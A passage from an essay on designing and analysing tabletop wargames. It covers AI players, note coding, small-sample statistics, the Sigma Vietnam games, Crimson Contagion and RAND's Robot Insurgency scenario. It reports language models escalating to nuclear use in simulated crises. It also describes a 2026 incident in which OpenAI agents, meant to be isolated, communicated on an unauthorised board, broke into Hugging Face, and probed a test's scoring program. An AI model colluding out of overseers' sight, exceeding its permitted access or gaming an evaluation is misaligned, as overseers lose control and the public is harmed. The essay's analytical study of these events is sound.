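Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, had proposed a different explanation about four months earlier. Language models learn from what people have written, and the classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve. Much less has been published about how to end a nuclear war early or how to live with defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and they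 keep their doubts for private meetings that aren't covered in any model's training data. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on the 580-player game and on both of the 2024 studies, suspects something similar. The Decoder quotes her as saying, "The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", a reference to the American general known for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons. She adds that her team doesn't really know why.

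GPT-4-Base provides some support for this explanation, because it chose nuclear attack far more often than the same model did after further training. But companies train their models on much the same public writing, which alone seems unlikely to explain why Claude and GPT-5.2 differ so much. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from the later training, in which people rate a model's answers and reward harmless ones. Panda and Reddie say he blames this training for escalation, but he argues nearly the opposite.

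League and Dawson's runs show that nuclear use is not inevitable when language models play a nuclear crisis. They also suggest that the goal is a likely cause, because it was the only thing that changed between the second and third versions. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of runs, which is unclear because League and Dawson report "a few runs each" but also call their work a "three-run study". If the goal made no difference and a third of all runs ended in nuclear use, one run of each version would still produce the observed pattern by chance 15 per cent of the time. Three runs of each would produce it about once in 300 times.

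The runs cannot explain Payne's results. Payne's players had both a goal and a menu. League and Dawson, whose first two versions had neither, say they do not know which difference mattered. They also cannot rule out the influence of training text. A goal may make a model look for a way to win, and it may then draw on nuclear threats from the books it was trained on.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

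League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one scenario and one fixed version of one model. Players would choose moves from a menu in half the runs and make free-form moves in the other half. In each half, they would either set their own goals or receive them from the organisers. Fifty runs of each of the four combinations would make 200 in total. Comparing the results would separate the effect of the goals from that of the menu. It would reveal little about the effect of training text, because the model in every run would have been trained on the same text.

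To test the effect of the training text as well, the organisers need an open-weight model that they can train further. They could make two copies and train one on a large collection of writing about compromise, ceasefires and accepting defeat. They would train the other on the same amount of writing about unrelated subjects, in case any extra training changes how a model plays. Testing all four combinations with both copies takes 400 runs. The explanations predict different patterns of nuclear use.

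| Source of nuclear use | Own goals, unrelated text | Own goals, de-escalation text | Assigned goal, unrelated text | Assigned goal, de-escalation text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals alone | Rare | Rare | Common | Common |
| Training text alone | Common | Rare | Common | Rare |
| A goal acting through the text | Rare | Rare | Common | Rare |

If the de-escalation text has no effect, that is only weak evidence that training text doesn't matter, because a few thousand extra documents may be too few to outweigh the model's earlier training data.

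If only the free-form games had an AI referee, the refereeing could cause a difference between those games and the menu games. The program should therefore turn each menu choice into a written order and send it to the same referee. All runs should last the same number of turns, since longer games give more chances for nuclear use. The experiment also needs a peaceful version of the assigned goal, such as settling the dispute without war, to help show whether players escalate because they have a goal or because the goal is aggressive. This adds another 200 runs, which is a small burden when the players are software.

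Some human teams should play the same game, with and without the assigned goal of settling the dispute on their own terms. If people also turn to nuclear weapons when given that goal, the models' behaviour looks less peculiar to AI.

### Why a thousand runs are not a thousand leaders

Running a game repeatedly with the same model averages out luck but not the model's bias, so the results can be precise and still wrong. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak repeatedly while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale.

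Suppose a share ρ of the variation in results comes from differences between players, and the rest comes from luck within each run. Then *n* runs by one player give as much information about players in general as single runs by *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent players. If ρ is 0.2, ten runs are equivalent to 3.6 players, 100 runs to 4.8, and 1,000 runs to 5.0. Adding more runs can't raise this number above 1/ρ, which is five in this example.

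Payne's results suggest that models differ greatly. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in only one of its six open-ended games. If Payne had run a thousand such games with GPT-5.2 on both sides, he might have reported that AI leaders rarely use nuclear weapons.

Using several models helps, but less than their number suggests, because their training overlaps so much. The sample also represents models rather than leaders. Writing a different personality into each prompt may not solve this, since Lamparth and colleagues found that their models behaved similarly whether they played pacifists or sociopaths. Panda and Reddie call it a category error to treat games between models as wargames, because wargames are meant to study human judgement. League and Dawson reply that leaders will increasingly decide with the help of AI, so a method for studying decisions should cover whoever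 or whatever makes them. Both pairs agree that games played only by models are mainly evidence about models.

### What AI players are good for now

AI models can help designers find gaps in a script even if they don't behave like real leaders. In Snow Globe, an AI player finished a tabletop exercise about an AI incident in under a minute, while a small group of people might need 20 minutes or more. Panda and Reddie suggest using models to look for contradictions in a scenario and to prepare answers to questions that players are likely to ask. The ministry with the hijacked logistics agent could run its nine injects 50 times overnight, with an AI player in every seat. If several of those players ask for something the script leaves out, such as the suppliers' own delivery records, the designers know to prepare an answer, although the number who ask doesn't indicate what real officials will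 do.

AI players can also suggest moves that everyone has overlooked. The designers let them write free-form orders, set aside those already in the script, and give the rest to experts, who reject any that could not work. A model's bias does less harm here than in a forecast, because one good suggestion among 50 bad ones is still useful. However, the suggestions may be less original than they look. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game.

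AI models increasingly take part in games with human players. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes games that the CIA designed with In-Q-Tel, the company behind Snow Globe, in which people play alongside or against AI characters. War Room reports that a few seminars at the US Army War College used language models to speed up adjudication in the 2026 academic year. Red Kraken played China against members of Congress. In such games the human decisions are still the evidence, and the players have to deal with a strange move by the model as they would with one by a human red team.

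The case for AI players is strongest when the exercise examines an AI adviser, because the organisers then want to know about that particular model. They should test the exact version that officials would consult, and repeat the test when the company updates it. They should also vary the deadline, because GPT-5.2 would have seemed safely restrained if tested only in open-ended games. They should test the instructions too. When Lamparth and colleagues added the president's priorities to the briefing, including avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels. Better instructions may help. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found that two simple interventions substantially reduced escalation in an earlier study's wargame.

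Testing the model alone leaves out the person who receives its advice. Rautenbach, in *Play to prevent*, is more troubled by the human failings that AI systems can trigger, including complacency. Rivera and colleagues worry that busy officials may approve an AI system's proposals with so little thought that the system is in effect in charge. A tabletop exercise can test for this directly by having each player write down a preferred response, hear the AI adviser's recommendation, and then record a final choice. In some runs, the control staff replace the recommendation with one that experts have judged bad. The organisers then count how many players abandon a sound plan for the bad one, and check whether players do so more often when they have five minutes to decide than when they have an hour.

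## Turning notes from play into findings

Some exercises produce a count, such as how many players give up a sound plan on bad advice. Most produce notes on hours of discussion instead, and two careful analysts may draw different findings from the same notes. Organisers can limit this disagreement by deciding before play what they will record and what they would count as an answer.

### Planning the record

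*The Data Collection and Management Plan*, from the Naval Postgraduate School, treats this decision as the foundation of a game's design. The organisers begin the plan once they and the sponsor agree on the objective and the issues. *Data Collection for Analysis* (Appleget and Cameron, 2019) states that a plan should at least list those objectives and issues, the data needed to address them, and when in the game each piece of data should appear. The timing is easy to forget, but if the ministry with the hijacked logistics agent wants to know whether its lawyer and the contractor's engineer read the contract differently, the contract has to come up while both are at the table.

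OpAnalytics, a website with guidance on analysing wargames, sets out the plan as a spreadsheet in which each row runs from a broad issue to a single item of data. One row of the ministry's plan, turned on its side, might look like this:

| Part of the plan | The ministry's entry |
|---|---|
| Issue | Can the ministry respond quickly to a hijacked agent? |
| Sub-issue | Authority to shut the agent down |
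| Essential element of analysis (the question the data must answer) | Do the players know who can give the order? |
| Measure | How many of the 12 players name the same official |
| Data element | Each player's written answer |
| When it appears | Just before the discussion of inject 4 |

If the last cell of a row is empty, the designers have to add an occasion to the script or drop the question. They can also consider cutting any inject that serves no row.

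### What note-takers record

A note-taker should write down who spoke, when, what they said and what came just before it, such as an inject, a question from the facilitator or another player's remark. Guesses about what the speaker meant belong in a separate column.

Smith and colleagues report that note-takers in RAND's Robot Insurgency runs also recorded needs that the discussion only implied. For example, when players asked whether the government could shut down only the riskiest machines, RAND's analysts inferred that the government needs to know which robots, vehicles and control systems are in use across the country. This inference is sensible, but the notes should make clear that it came from the analysts.

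An audio recording settles what somebody said. OpAnalytics warns that it can still be hard to use when several people talk at once, that microphones miss conversations during breaks, and that finding a passage is slow without time codes. A note-taker solves the last problem by writing the time beside each entry. Some officials will also speak less freely if they know they are being recorded, so the organisers may have to choose between candour and accuracy.

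Analysts should read the notes during the exercise, while they can still correct gaps. If the notes from the first turn don't identify the speakers, for instance, the note-taker can start recording them in the second. OpAnalytics also expects analysts to form preliminary insights during play and to become more confident in some of them as observations accumulate. However, an analyst who decides early that the contract is the problem will tend to interpret later discussion as evidence for that view. Analysts can guard against this with little effort by writing down the idea, the time, and what would count against it.

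### Coding the notes

Coding means attaching a label from a fixed list to each statement so analysts can compare runs. The list should define every label and give one example that qualifies and one that does not. Four invented entries from the ministry's exercise show how this works.

| Player | Note | What came just before | Label | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics chief | Wants the suppliers' own delivery records | Inject 1, on the missing brake parts | Information wanted | Unprompted |
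| Lawyer | Doubts that the deputy minister can suspend the agent without notice | The facilitator asked who can order a shutdown | Dispute over authority | Answer to a question |
| Engineer | Warns that a shutdown stops deliveries for four days | Inject 4, which gives this figure | None | Premise of the script |
| Commander | Suggests that units borrow parts from one another | The engineer's warning | Option not in the script | Unprompted |

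A second coder then labels the same notes without seeing the first coder's labels. Suppose both coders decide whether each of 100 statements is a request for a capability. One marks 30 and the other 25, with 20 in common. Both leave the same 65 unmarked, so they agree on 85. If they had marked the same numbers at random, they would have agreed on about 60, since 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.60. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is the improvement over chance divided by the largest improvement possible, which here is (0.85 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or about 0.63. Conventions differ, but many researchers would want a kappa of at least 0.6 or 0.7 before relying on a label.

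Correcting for chance matters most when a label is rare. If two coders each mark five statements in 100 and never mark the same one, they agree on the other 90, but kappa is slightly below zero. The organisers should report the figure calculated before the coders discuss their differences, because afterwards they will agree on nearly everything.

In the Robot Insurgency series, the analysts who identified the key issues had watched the sessions and later reviewed the notes. Having been in the room helps analysts recognize tone and sarcasm, but they may also remember the most forceful speaker best, so the second coder should be somebody who wasn't there. Smith and colleagues do not mention a second coder.

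The list of labels can itself produce a finding. Smith and colleagues write that the players' assessments and advice "consistently hinged on" their judgements about key issues, and Shenk and colleagues report the same thing in almost the same words about a pandemic. RAND's analysts read the notes from every scenario to find the issues on which the discussion hinged, so they were likely to find some, and the informative result is which ones they found.

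Analysts can compare runs in a grid with a column for each run and a row for each label. A label counts once per run, even if one player returns to the subject repeatedly. The grid also needs to show whether a group that did not raise a point had an opportunity to. For example, two of RAND's groups raised the concerns about security and civil rights during backcasting, which not every group did. If only those two groups did backcasting, every group that had the chance to raise the concerns did so.

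### Where a finding came from

The Air Force Wargaming Institute's *The Structure of Wargaming* requires that findings rest on data generated by the game. A fact the designers wrote into the script does not qualify, even if every player repeats it. Analysts can therefore check whether the script stated each proposed finding and, if not, whether the facilitator asked for it or a list of options included it. Only the remaining findings count as unprompted. Analysts should also treat a deliberate gap in the briefing as a prompt, because players will nearly always ask about it.

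Smith and colleagues outline each turn of Robot Insurgency and the decisions that it put to players, which is enough for a provisional check.

| Finding | Runs | What the scenario supplied | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents spread worldwide without control | All four | The briefing for turn 2 announced it | Premise |
| The government needs rapid attribution | All four | Turn 1 withheld the culprit and asked how to respond to the uncertainty | Largely built in |
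| Leaders need to know whether more attacks are coming | All four | Turn 1 asked how to prevent them | Largely an answer to a question |
| The government needs a way to shut down selected machines | All four | In turn 1 the government was already considering a shutdown | Partly built in |
| The best responses to China, terrorists and a rogue agent conflict | No count given | Turn 1 mentioned both military options against states and containing AI agents | Mostly the players' reasoning |
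| Washington needs a private channel to Beijing about rogue AI | All four | Nothing in the outline | Apparently unprompted |
| Leaders need to know how the public will react | Two | Nothing in the outline | Unprompted |
| Ordinary networks may be unsafe for coordinating a response | One | Turn 2 had agents spreading through global digital systems | Unprompted inference |

The need for attribution tops RAND's list of takeaways, but we learn little from its appearance in all four runs, because people asked to respond to an unknown attacker will want to find out who it is.

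The conflict between the responses is better evidence. The players worked out that they might need China's help within days of an attack that some of them would have blamed on China. Withholding the culprit's identity did not guarantee this result, since the players could have settled on one response that suited every suspect. But the scenario did contribute to it by presenting military action and the containment of AI agents together from the start.

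The number of groups that raised a point is therefore a poor guide to what players discovered in an exercise. Most of the points raised in all four runs had some basis in the script or its questions, while a few players thought of the worries about the public and about compromised networks themselves. An analyst who keeps only the points that every group raised will discard some of the most useful ones.

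Every group also wanted to counterattack the rogue agent. League and Dawson note that games give players a strong bias towards action that real life does not. The organisers could test how much the game setting contributed to this response by adding "take no offensive action for 24 hours" to the list of options in half the runs.

### What a few runs can establish

Even if four groups out of four do the same thing in this scenario, the share of all such groups that would do it could still be only about half. If that share is *r* and the runs are independent, the chance that all four groups do it is *r*^4. With *r* at 30 per cent, that would happen less than once in 100 series of four. The chance is exactly 5 per cent when *r* is 0.05^(1/4), or about 47 per cent. Statisticians call this value a one-sided 95 per cent lower bound.

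The same reasoning applies to events that never happen in play. If none of seven groups orders an attack, the upper bound on the attack rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/7), or about 35 per cent. At that rate, all seven groups would decline to attack 5 per cent of the time.

| Number of runs | If it happens every time, the rate is at least | If it never happens, the rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
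| 4 | 47% | 53% |
| 7 | 65% | 35% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |

Mixed results are even less informative. Two of the four groups discussed the public's reaction, so the two-sided 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of groups that would do so runs from 7 to 93 per cent.

These calculations count each group as one case, because people who argue for two hours and then agree on advice have made one decision between them. Treating the 50 people in the four Robot Insurgency runs as independent cases would raise the lower bound from 47 to 94 per cent. The analysts can treat answers that players write down privately before any discussion as nearly independent, although the players shared a briefing. The ministry's three runs would yield 36 such answers.

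The runs also have to be independent of one another, and RAND's were not fully independent. Smith and colleagues drew on earlier runs to sharpen the discussion, and the small changes they made along the way included changes to the courses of action. If the first group argued about attribution and the designers then made that dilemma clearer, later groups would argue about it partly because the first one had. Organisers who want to count runs can treat the first as a trial and freeze the script afterwards. If they have to change it, they can number the versions and report the count for each.

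Comparing two versions of a scenario takes many more games. Suppose groups escalate 20 per cent of the time in one condition and 50 per cent in the other, with *n* games in each. If the true rate were 35 per cent in both, the observed difference would vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65/*n*), or 0.675/√*n*. A difference is significant at the 5 per cent level only if it is more than 1.96 times that. With true rates of 20 and 50 per cent, the observed difference varies around 0.30 with a standard deviation of √((0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5)/*n*), or 0.640/√*n*. For an 80 per cent chance of a significant result, 0.30 must be 0.84 of these standard deviations above the threshold. So √*n* must be (1.96 × 0.675 + 0.84 × 0.640)/0.30, or about 6.2, which means 39 games in each condition.

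| Escalation rates to tell apart | Games needed in each condition |
|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 10 |
| 20% and 50% | 39 |
| 20% and 30% | 294 |

Running 39 games in each of two conditions would take almost 1,000 players in groups of RAND's size. RAND's first 52 runs averaged fewer than six runs per scenario. Even the 580-player wargame on attacks against nuclear command systems, with roughly 29 teams in each condition, had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting a difference between rates of 20 and 50 per cent. Designers of experimental games often move them online for this reason. League and Dawson find that most of the self-described analytic wargames they reviewed lack adequate significance tests, allowance for bias, or enough control games.

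All these bounds describe what another few dozen AI policy specialists would probably do in this scenario. More runs would not make them estimates about a real cabinet or a real attack.

A small series of games can still be useful. In War on the Rocks, Panda and Reddie write that part of a game's value lies in how players reach their decisions, especially when organisers run it only once or twice. A single run can also show that something is possible. If one group of experienced officials plans an entire response over networks that the attacker controls, the government learns that capable people can make this mistake, though not how often they would.

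### What the after-action report should disclose

Readers can check a finding's origin and count only if the organisers publish enough about the exercise. Smith and colleagues publish more than many organisers do, but they leave gaps.

| What to disclose | What the reader can then judge | In the Robot Insurgency report |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Which findings were premises | A summary of both turns |
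| Changes between runs | Whether the runs are comparable | Small changes, not itemised |
| Players | Whom the findings represent | Four categories, counted for each run |
| Prompts | Which findings answered a question | The main decisions in each turn, but not the full list of courses of action |
| Dissent | Whether a group was divided | The dispute about what citizens should do; elsewhere mostly "many" or "some" players |
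| Coding | Whether others would reach the same findings | A review of the notes by analysts who had watched |

Organisers sometimes have good reasons to hold back the script. Future players might read it, and RAND intends to use this scenario again. Organisers can publish the script after the last run, without any detail that would help an attacker. Leaving out the list of prompts is harder to justify, since it is short and readers need it to judge which findings to discount.

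When players dissent, their reasons are more useful than their number. For example, reporting that 11 of 12 players favoured a shutdown could mislead readers if the report omitted that the twelfth, the engineer, expected the backup to restart the agent automatically. At the end, a facilitator can ask each dissenter to give their reason in one sentence, then read it back to check that it was recorded accurately.

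The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Examining Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity and Resilience*, an after-action report on an exercise about a cyber attack on essential services, also identifies some questions the exercise was not designed to answer. The ministry should identify such questions for its own exercise, starting with how likely a hijacking is.

### Running the scenario again with the missing capability

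When players ask for a capability, the organisers can give it to the next groups and see whether they do better. Smith and colleagues plan to do this with capabilities such as rapid attribution, and may also ask players to criticise ready-made playbooks. As of October 2026, RAND does not appear to have published the results of such a comparison. The 2026 reports on the Viral Uplift scenario and the European exercises cover new scenarios.

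The capability has to appear in a form that an agency could realistically deliver. If the briefing announces that rogue AI agents launched the attack, the organisers are testing perfect attribution, which no agency can provide. A better inject would arrive half an hour into the first turn and put the probability of a rogue agent at 80 per cent. Such an assessment is wrong one time in five, so in some runs it should mistakenly point to China instead, to show the consequences of a confident error.

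The organisers also need to choose a measure of success beforehand. One possible measure is whether a group's advice in turn 1 includes a step it has to reverse in turn 2, such as mobilising against China a week before asking for China's help. Two coders who do not know which groups had the capability can judge this from the written recommendations.

The groups without the capability should play during the same months as the groups with it, with versions assigned at random. RAND cannot simply use its four runs from spring 2025 as the comparison, because players in late 2026 have read about real AI agents attacking companies, and this alone could change their advice.

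With only eight groups, four in each condition, only an extreme result is good evidence of an effect. Suppose all four groups with attribution avoid a reversal and all four without it have one. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight groups avoid a reversal, and only one matches this pattern, so luck would produce it once in 70 times. If one of the groups without attribution also avoids a reversal, the chance rises to 4 in 56, or about 7 per cent, which is too high for most researchers to accept the result as evidence of an effect.

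If attribution makes no difference, the organisers should find out why before advising against it. The players may have distrusted the assessment, or it may have arrived after they had made up their minds. Another version of the exercise could supply secure communications instead. If these help more than attribution, a government that can fund only one of the two has a reason to choose secure communications, even though only one of the original groups requested them.

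### Handing findings to other methods

Speakers on a podcast from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) repeat a cliché of the field, that wargames are better at creating questions than answers. They place the game within a longer cycle of research that also includes analysis and modelling. The US Navy has organised its research along these lines. The Naval War College describes an Analytic Master Plan in which gaming is one of several "pillars", alongside intelligence, studies, experiments, live exercises, testing and simulation.

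To hand a finding on, the organisers restate it as a question that another method can answer, and name someone to answer it by a certain date. The ministry's exercise might produce these:

| What happened in play | What remains unknown | Who should find out, and how |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer and the engineer disagreed about suspending the agent | What the contract and the law allow | Lawyers review the contract and the minister's powers |
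| Every group accepted that a shutdown would stop deliveries for four days | Whether four days is right | Engineers shut down and restart a copy of the agent |
| Clerks had no telephone numbers for suppliers | Whether ordering by hand works at all | Staff place a morning's real orders by telephone |
| Several players suspected a hostile state | Who is likely to try this | Intelligence analysts examine past intrusions |

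Robot Insurgency would lead to similar work, none of which depends on believing that AI agents will escape. Engineers could test whether a shutdown command still reaches a robot after an attacker has taken over its software, and lawyers could establish whether the government can legally order a private company to send that command.

The work can also start with a draft plan and move to an exercise. CNA's *From Exercises to Real World Readiness Enhancing Cyber Response* (2025) explains how the American research organisation typically helps local governments prepare for cyber attacks. CNA holds workshops to develop a response plan, then uses tabletop exercises to test the draft. For one large US city, it followed the exercise with an after-action report and an improvement plan.

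The answers may require a new script. Suppose the engineers find that the copy restarts in nine hours. Many players who left the intruder in the system to protect four days of deliveries would probably have shut the agent down if they had known this. The ministry should then correct inject 4 before it draws any conclusion from the players' choice.

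## How exercises compare with later events, and how they mislead

Engineers can restart a copy of the ministry's logistics agent and learn within a day whether the script had the right figure for a shutdown. Nobody can check a whole exercise that quickly, because the crisis it depicts may come years later or not at all. If something similar happens, people search the old script for resemblances, which a long script always contains.

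### What would count as success

An exercise can produce a correct forecast, find a real weakness, or lead someone to repair one. A forecast counts only if somebody wrote it down before the event, in enough detail that it could have turned out wrong. Few exercises produce such a forecast, and Girven describes the goal of RAND's AGI series as "not prediction but preparedness". A weakness is real if it also exists outside the game. An organisation can often check this at once by reading its contracts or calling its duty officer. A repair is a change to a law, a plan or a machine that works under strain.

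A useful exercise can produce a forecast that turns out wrong because someone fixed the weakness it exposed. For example, if players predict that an intruder will stop a ministry's deliveries, the ministry may build a backup that keeps them going. An accurate forecast doesn't help anyone at the time if nobody acts on it.

### The Sigma games on Vietnam

Between 1962 and 1967 the staff of the US Joint Chiefs ran the Sigma games, a secret series about the war in Vietnam. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that each game took almost 1,000 hours of work and that some of the country's most senior officials played. The lesson of the 1962 game was that American troops sent into such a conflict would "be there for some time".

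SIGMA I-64 ran from 6 to 9 April 1964. Three weeks earlier, President Johnson had ordered preparations for bombing North Vietnam at 30 days' notice. Supporters of bombing expected Hanoi to call off its war in the South to save its new industry. The archive record of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964) lists three teams of about 15 players and "free adjudication", meaning the control team decided results by judgement instead of fixed rules.

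*CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, a CIA history by Harold Ford, reports that the blue team escalated against the North, the red team responded by sending many more troops into the South, and the already bad situation there got worse. That left the United States with two poor options. It could expand the war and risk China intervening in force, as it had in Korea, or start to pull back and lose credibility.

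According to Ford's *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*, General Curtis LeMay, then head of the Air Force, reviewed the game on its last day and furiously charged that it was rigged. LeMay was partly right. Under free adjudication, bombing failed partly because the referees judged that it would, and a few dozen officers in the Pentagon could not discover how much punishment a country would endure. But they could show that Hanoi had a plausible reply that the plan could not counter, which was a weakness regardless of who refereed.

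Ford and another CIA player in the game sent the agency's director, John McCone, a critique arguing that the Viet Cong drew most of their strength from the South, so attacks on the North could not guarantee victory. A few weeks later George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why the government was considering air strikes that a recent wargame had found ineffective. Sustained bombing began in early 1965. Ford found no sign that Ball got an answer, and concluded that the game apparently had no effect on planning.

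The government had also received the same warning without a game. In March 1964 a group of intelligence officers under Robert Johnson of the State Department spent about two weeks on the question and concluded that bombing would not bring Hanoi to the conference table. According to Kempster (1985), *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, Johnson said this made no difference because policymakers felt they had no alternative, since a negotiated settlement would probably have led to an early communist takeover. Johnson admitted that his group had no better strategy to offer, and officials can easily set aside a warning that comes without an alternative.

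Sixty years later, the games are known for their predictions. The Hoover Institution (2024), which holds documents from six of them, credits the series with accurately predicting the dates of the bombing campaign and of the Marines' landing at Da Nang, the need for up to 500,000 troops, and massive discontent at home. Predicting the dates is less impressive than it sounds, because officers who knew the government's contingency plans would almost inevitably write games that resembled them.

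The games also have a mixed record on predicting public discontent. The final report on SIGMA I-64 said that strong public and congressional support was necessary. But Ford and his colleague complained that the game had seriously underestimated public opinion, and in 1966 the control staff thought the American team was still giving it too little weight. Much of the warning came from critics of how the games were played. The players' fear of Chinese intervention is harder to judge, because China sent support troops but never fought as it had in Korea, and the United States limited its war partly out of the same fear.

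Later accounts have also made the games' influence seem neater than it was. Schneider and Ganz name McCone among the players whose confidence in bombing declined because of the games. Yet according to the CIA history, in late May 1964, about six weeks after SIGMA I-64, he urged that any attack on the North be a hard one and argued that air strikes might be conclusive. A later game may have changed his mind. Kempster describes a game in the late summer of 1964 in which General Earle Wheeler led the North Vietnamese team, whereas Ford describes a working-level game in April. Kempster's account fits SIGMA II-64 better. *SIGMA II-64 Memorandum from W.Y. Smith to Bundy* proposed mid-September for that game, and National Security Advisor McGeorge Bundy agreed to play.

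An exercise can also resemble a later event by luck. According to the archive record of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* (1965), senior officials usually held three or four such exercises a year, on all subjects, which would make roughly 20 over the Sigma years. If each had a 10 per cent chance of resembling some later event by luck, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent, and people would remember that one.

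However, games with different scenarios and players repeatedly led to the main finding that bombing alone would not make Hanoi stop, so luck is a poor explanation for it. Nobody fixed the real weakness that the series had exposed.

### Crimson Contagion

From 13 to 16 August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion, a functional exercise, in which staff work from their real operations centres but respond to invented events. Two tabletop exercises and a seminar led up to it earlier that year. Nineteen federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals took part. In the scenario, tourists in China catch a new strain of influenza and carry it home. Play began 47 days after the scenario's first US case, with forecasts of 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths nationwide.

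HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) reports that HHS was responsible for leading the response but had no power to assign tasks to other departments and no money to pay them. HHS would have needed over $10 billion immediately for vaccines and supplies. American factories could not make enough masks, syringes or drugs, and in a global outbreak other countries would compete for the same imports.

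The final report is dated January 2020, the month COVID-19 reached the United States, and many of these shortages proved real. HuffPost, citing a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons. The criticism is fairer for some findings than for others, because HHS had only five months to act on them. The times in this table are rough estimates.

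| Weakness found in August 2019 | Repair | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| HHS and the federal emergency agency both sent briefings to the White House | Choose one sender | Days |
| States had no standard form for reporting to Washington | Write one | Weeks |
| HHS could not give tasks to other departments | A new presidential directive or law | Months |
| No money was ready for a large response | A vote in Congress | Months |
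| The country made too few medical supplies | New factories and sources of raw materials | Years |

Even a government that acted promptly could not have built the factories by January, but it could have decided who briefs the White House. If after-action reports assigned each finding to a responsible official or agency and set a deadline, later readers could tell whether a problem went unfixed because of neglect or bad luck.

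HHS knew about the leadership problem before the exercise. It designed the series because the 2009 influenza pandemic and the Ebola and Zika outbreaks had shown that the country was poorly prepared for emergencies not led by its usual disaster agency. Congress also allocated $5.4 billion in emergency funding for Ebola, some of which went to the office that later ran Crimson Contagion, according to Pulse Uganda's *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*.

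According to a newspaper story carried by Government Technology, the *Crimson Contagion* exercise had "almost eerily played out in real life". The story counted 15 participating states and credited the exercise to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists 12 states and credits its own preparedness office. Both the exercise's virus and the real one spread from China with travellers, but the players had a stockpile of partly useful vaccine and a class of drugs that worked against the virus, and doctors in early 2020 had neither. The exercise's main findings also don't mention a faulty test, although the CDC's first test kits failed in February 2020 and the country lost weeks. No smallpox outbreak followed *Dark Winter*, the 2001 smallpox exercise, but people don't generally count that against exercises as a method.

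### Robot Insurgency and the events of 2026

The first turn of RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario is set in late 2025 or early 2026. No lethal attack by AI agents occurred in that period, so the scenario was wrong as a forecast, although Smith and colleagues never offered it as one.

A smaller incident followed between 11 and 13 July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking ability, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which it published in August 2026.

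METR published its independent investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, in the same month. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

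| Concern in Robot Insurgency | What happened in July 2026 | Borne out? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can quickly say who attacked | OpenAI identified its agents nine days after the attack began | Yes |
| Government depends on companies for information about an AI system | OpenAI made the connection, and METR and OpenAI published the details | Yes |
| Leaders need to know whether an attack was deliberate | METR had to reconstruct the agents' aims from their behaviour | Yes |
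| Rogue agents have no known motives and do not communicate | The agents left thousands of messages that investigators could study | No |
| Agents turn robots, vehicles and water systems against people | The agents attacked a software company, and nobody died | No |
| Agents spread worldwide beyond anyone's control | OpenAI identified the agents and moved to contain them | No |

The most useful match with later events is the government's dependence on companies. Smith and colleagues report that the government would have little information about an AI system's behaviour and would need to get it from whoever owned or ran the affected networks. Players also noted that most of the people able to analyse such a system work in the private sector. The outline of the script did not include this point, and a government can act on it even if it does not expect an AI uprising.

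Another match between the exercise and later events is almost no evidence of foresight. In the script, the players learn a week after the attack that AI agents were responsible, and OpenAI took nine days to learn this in the real incident. RAND's designers needed a gap between two turns, and any gap from a few days to a few weeks would now look like a good prediction.

The scenario's central dilemma was whether to mobilise against China or seek its help, and RAND's players feared that Washington would mobilise when it needed the help. The attack on Hugging Face was too small to force a president to make that choice, so it provides no evidence of how a real president would behave during four days of uncertainty.

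In a 2026 case involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the government learned of the incident only months later. Players in a tabletop exercise don't face this delay, because the facilitator begins by announcing the crisis. RAND's players asked for ways to analyse an AI system, trace its owner and work with AI companies, but the list of capabilities and playbooks includes no duty to report incidents. They may not have thought of one because they already knew about the crisis from the script. A designer could open the first turn with a letter from a company about an incident three months earlier, and ask the players what they would have done if they had known at the time.

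All four groups of players wanted a private channel to Beijing for talking about rogue AI. On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a wider dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The two governments were to hold their next exchange by November. No evidence connects the decision with RAND's exercises. Researchers had proposed crisis hotlines for AI years earlier, and the summer's incidents gave both governments a more obvious reason to talk. It is too early to say whether the channel works, since nobody has yet had to use it in a crisis.

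### Players face no real consequences

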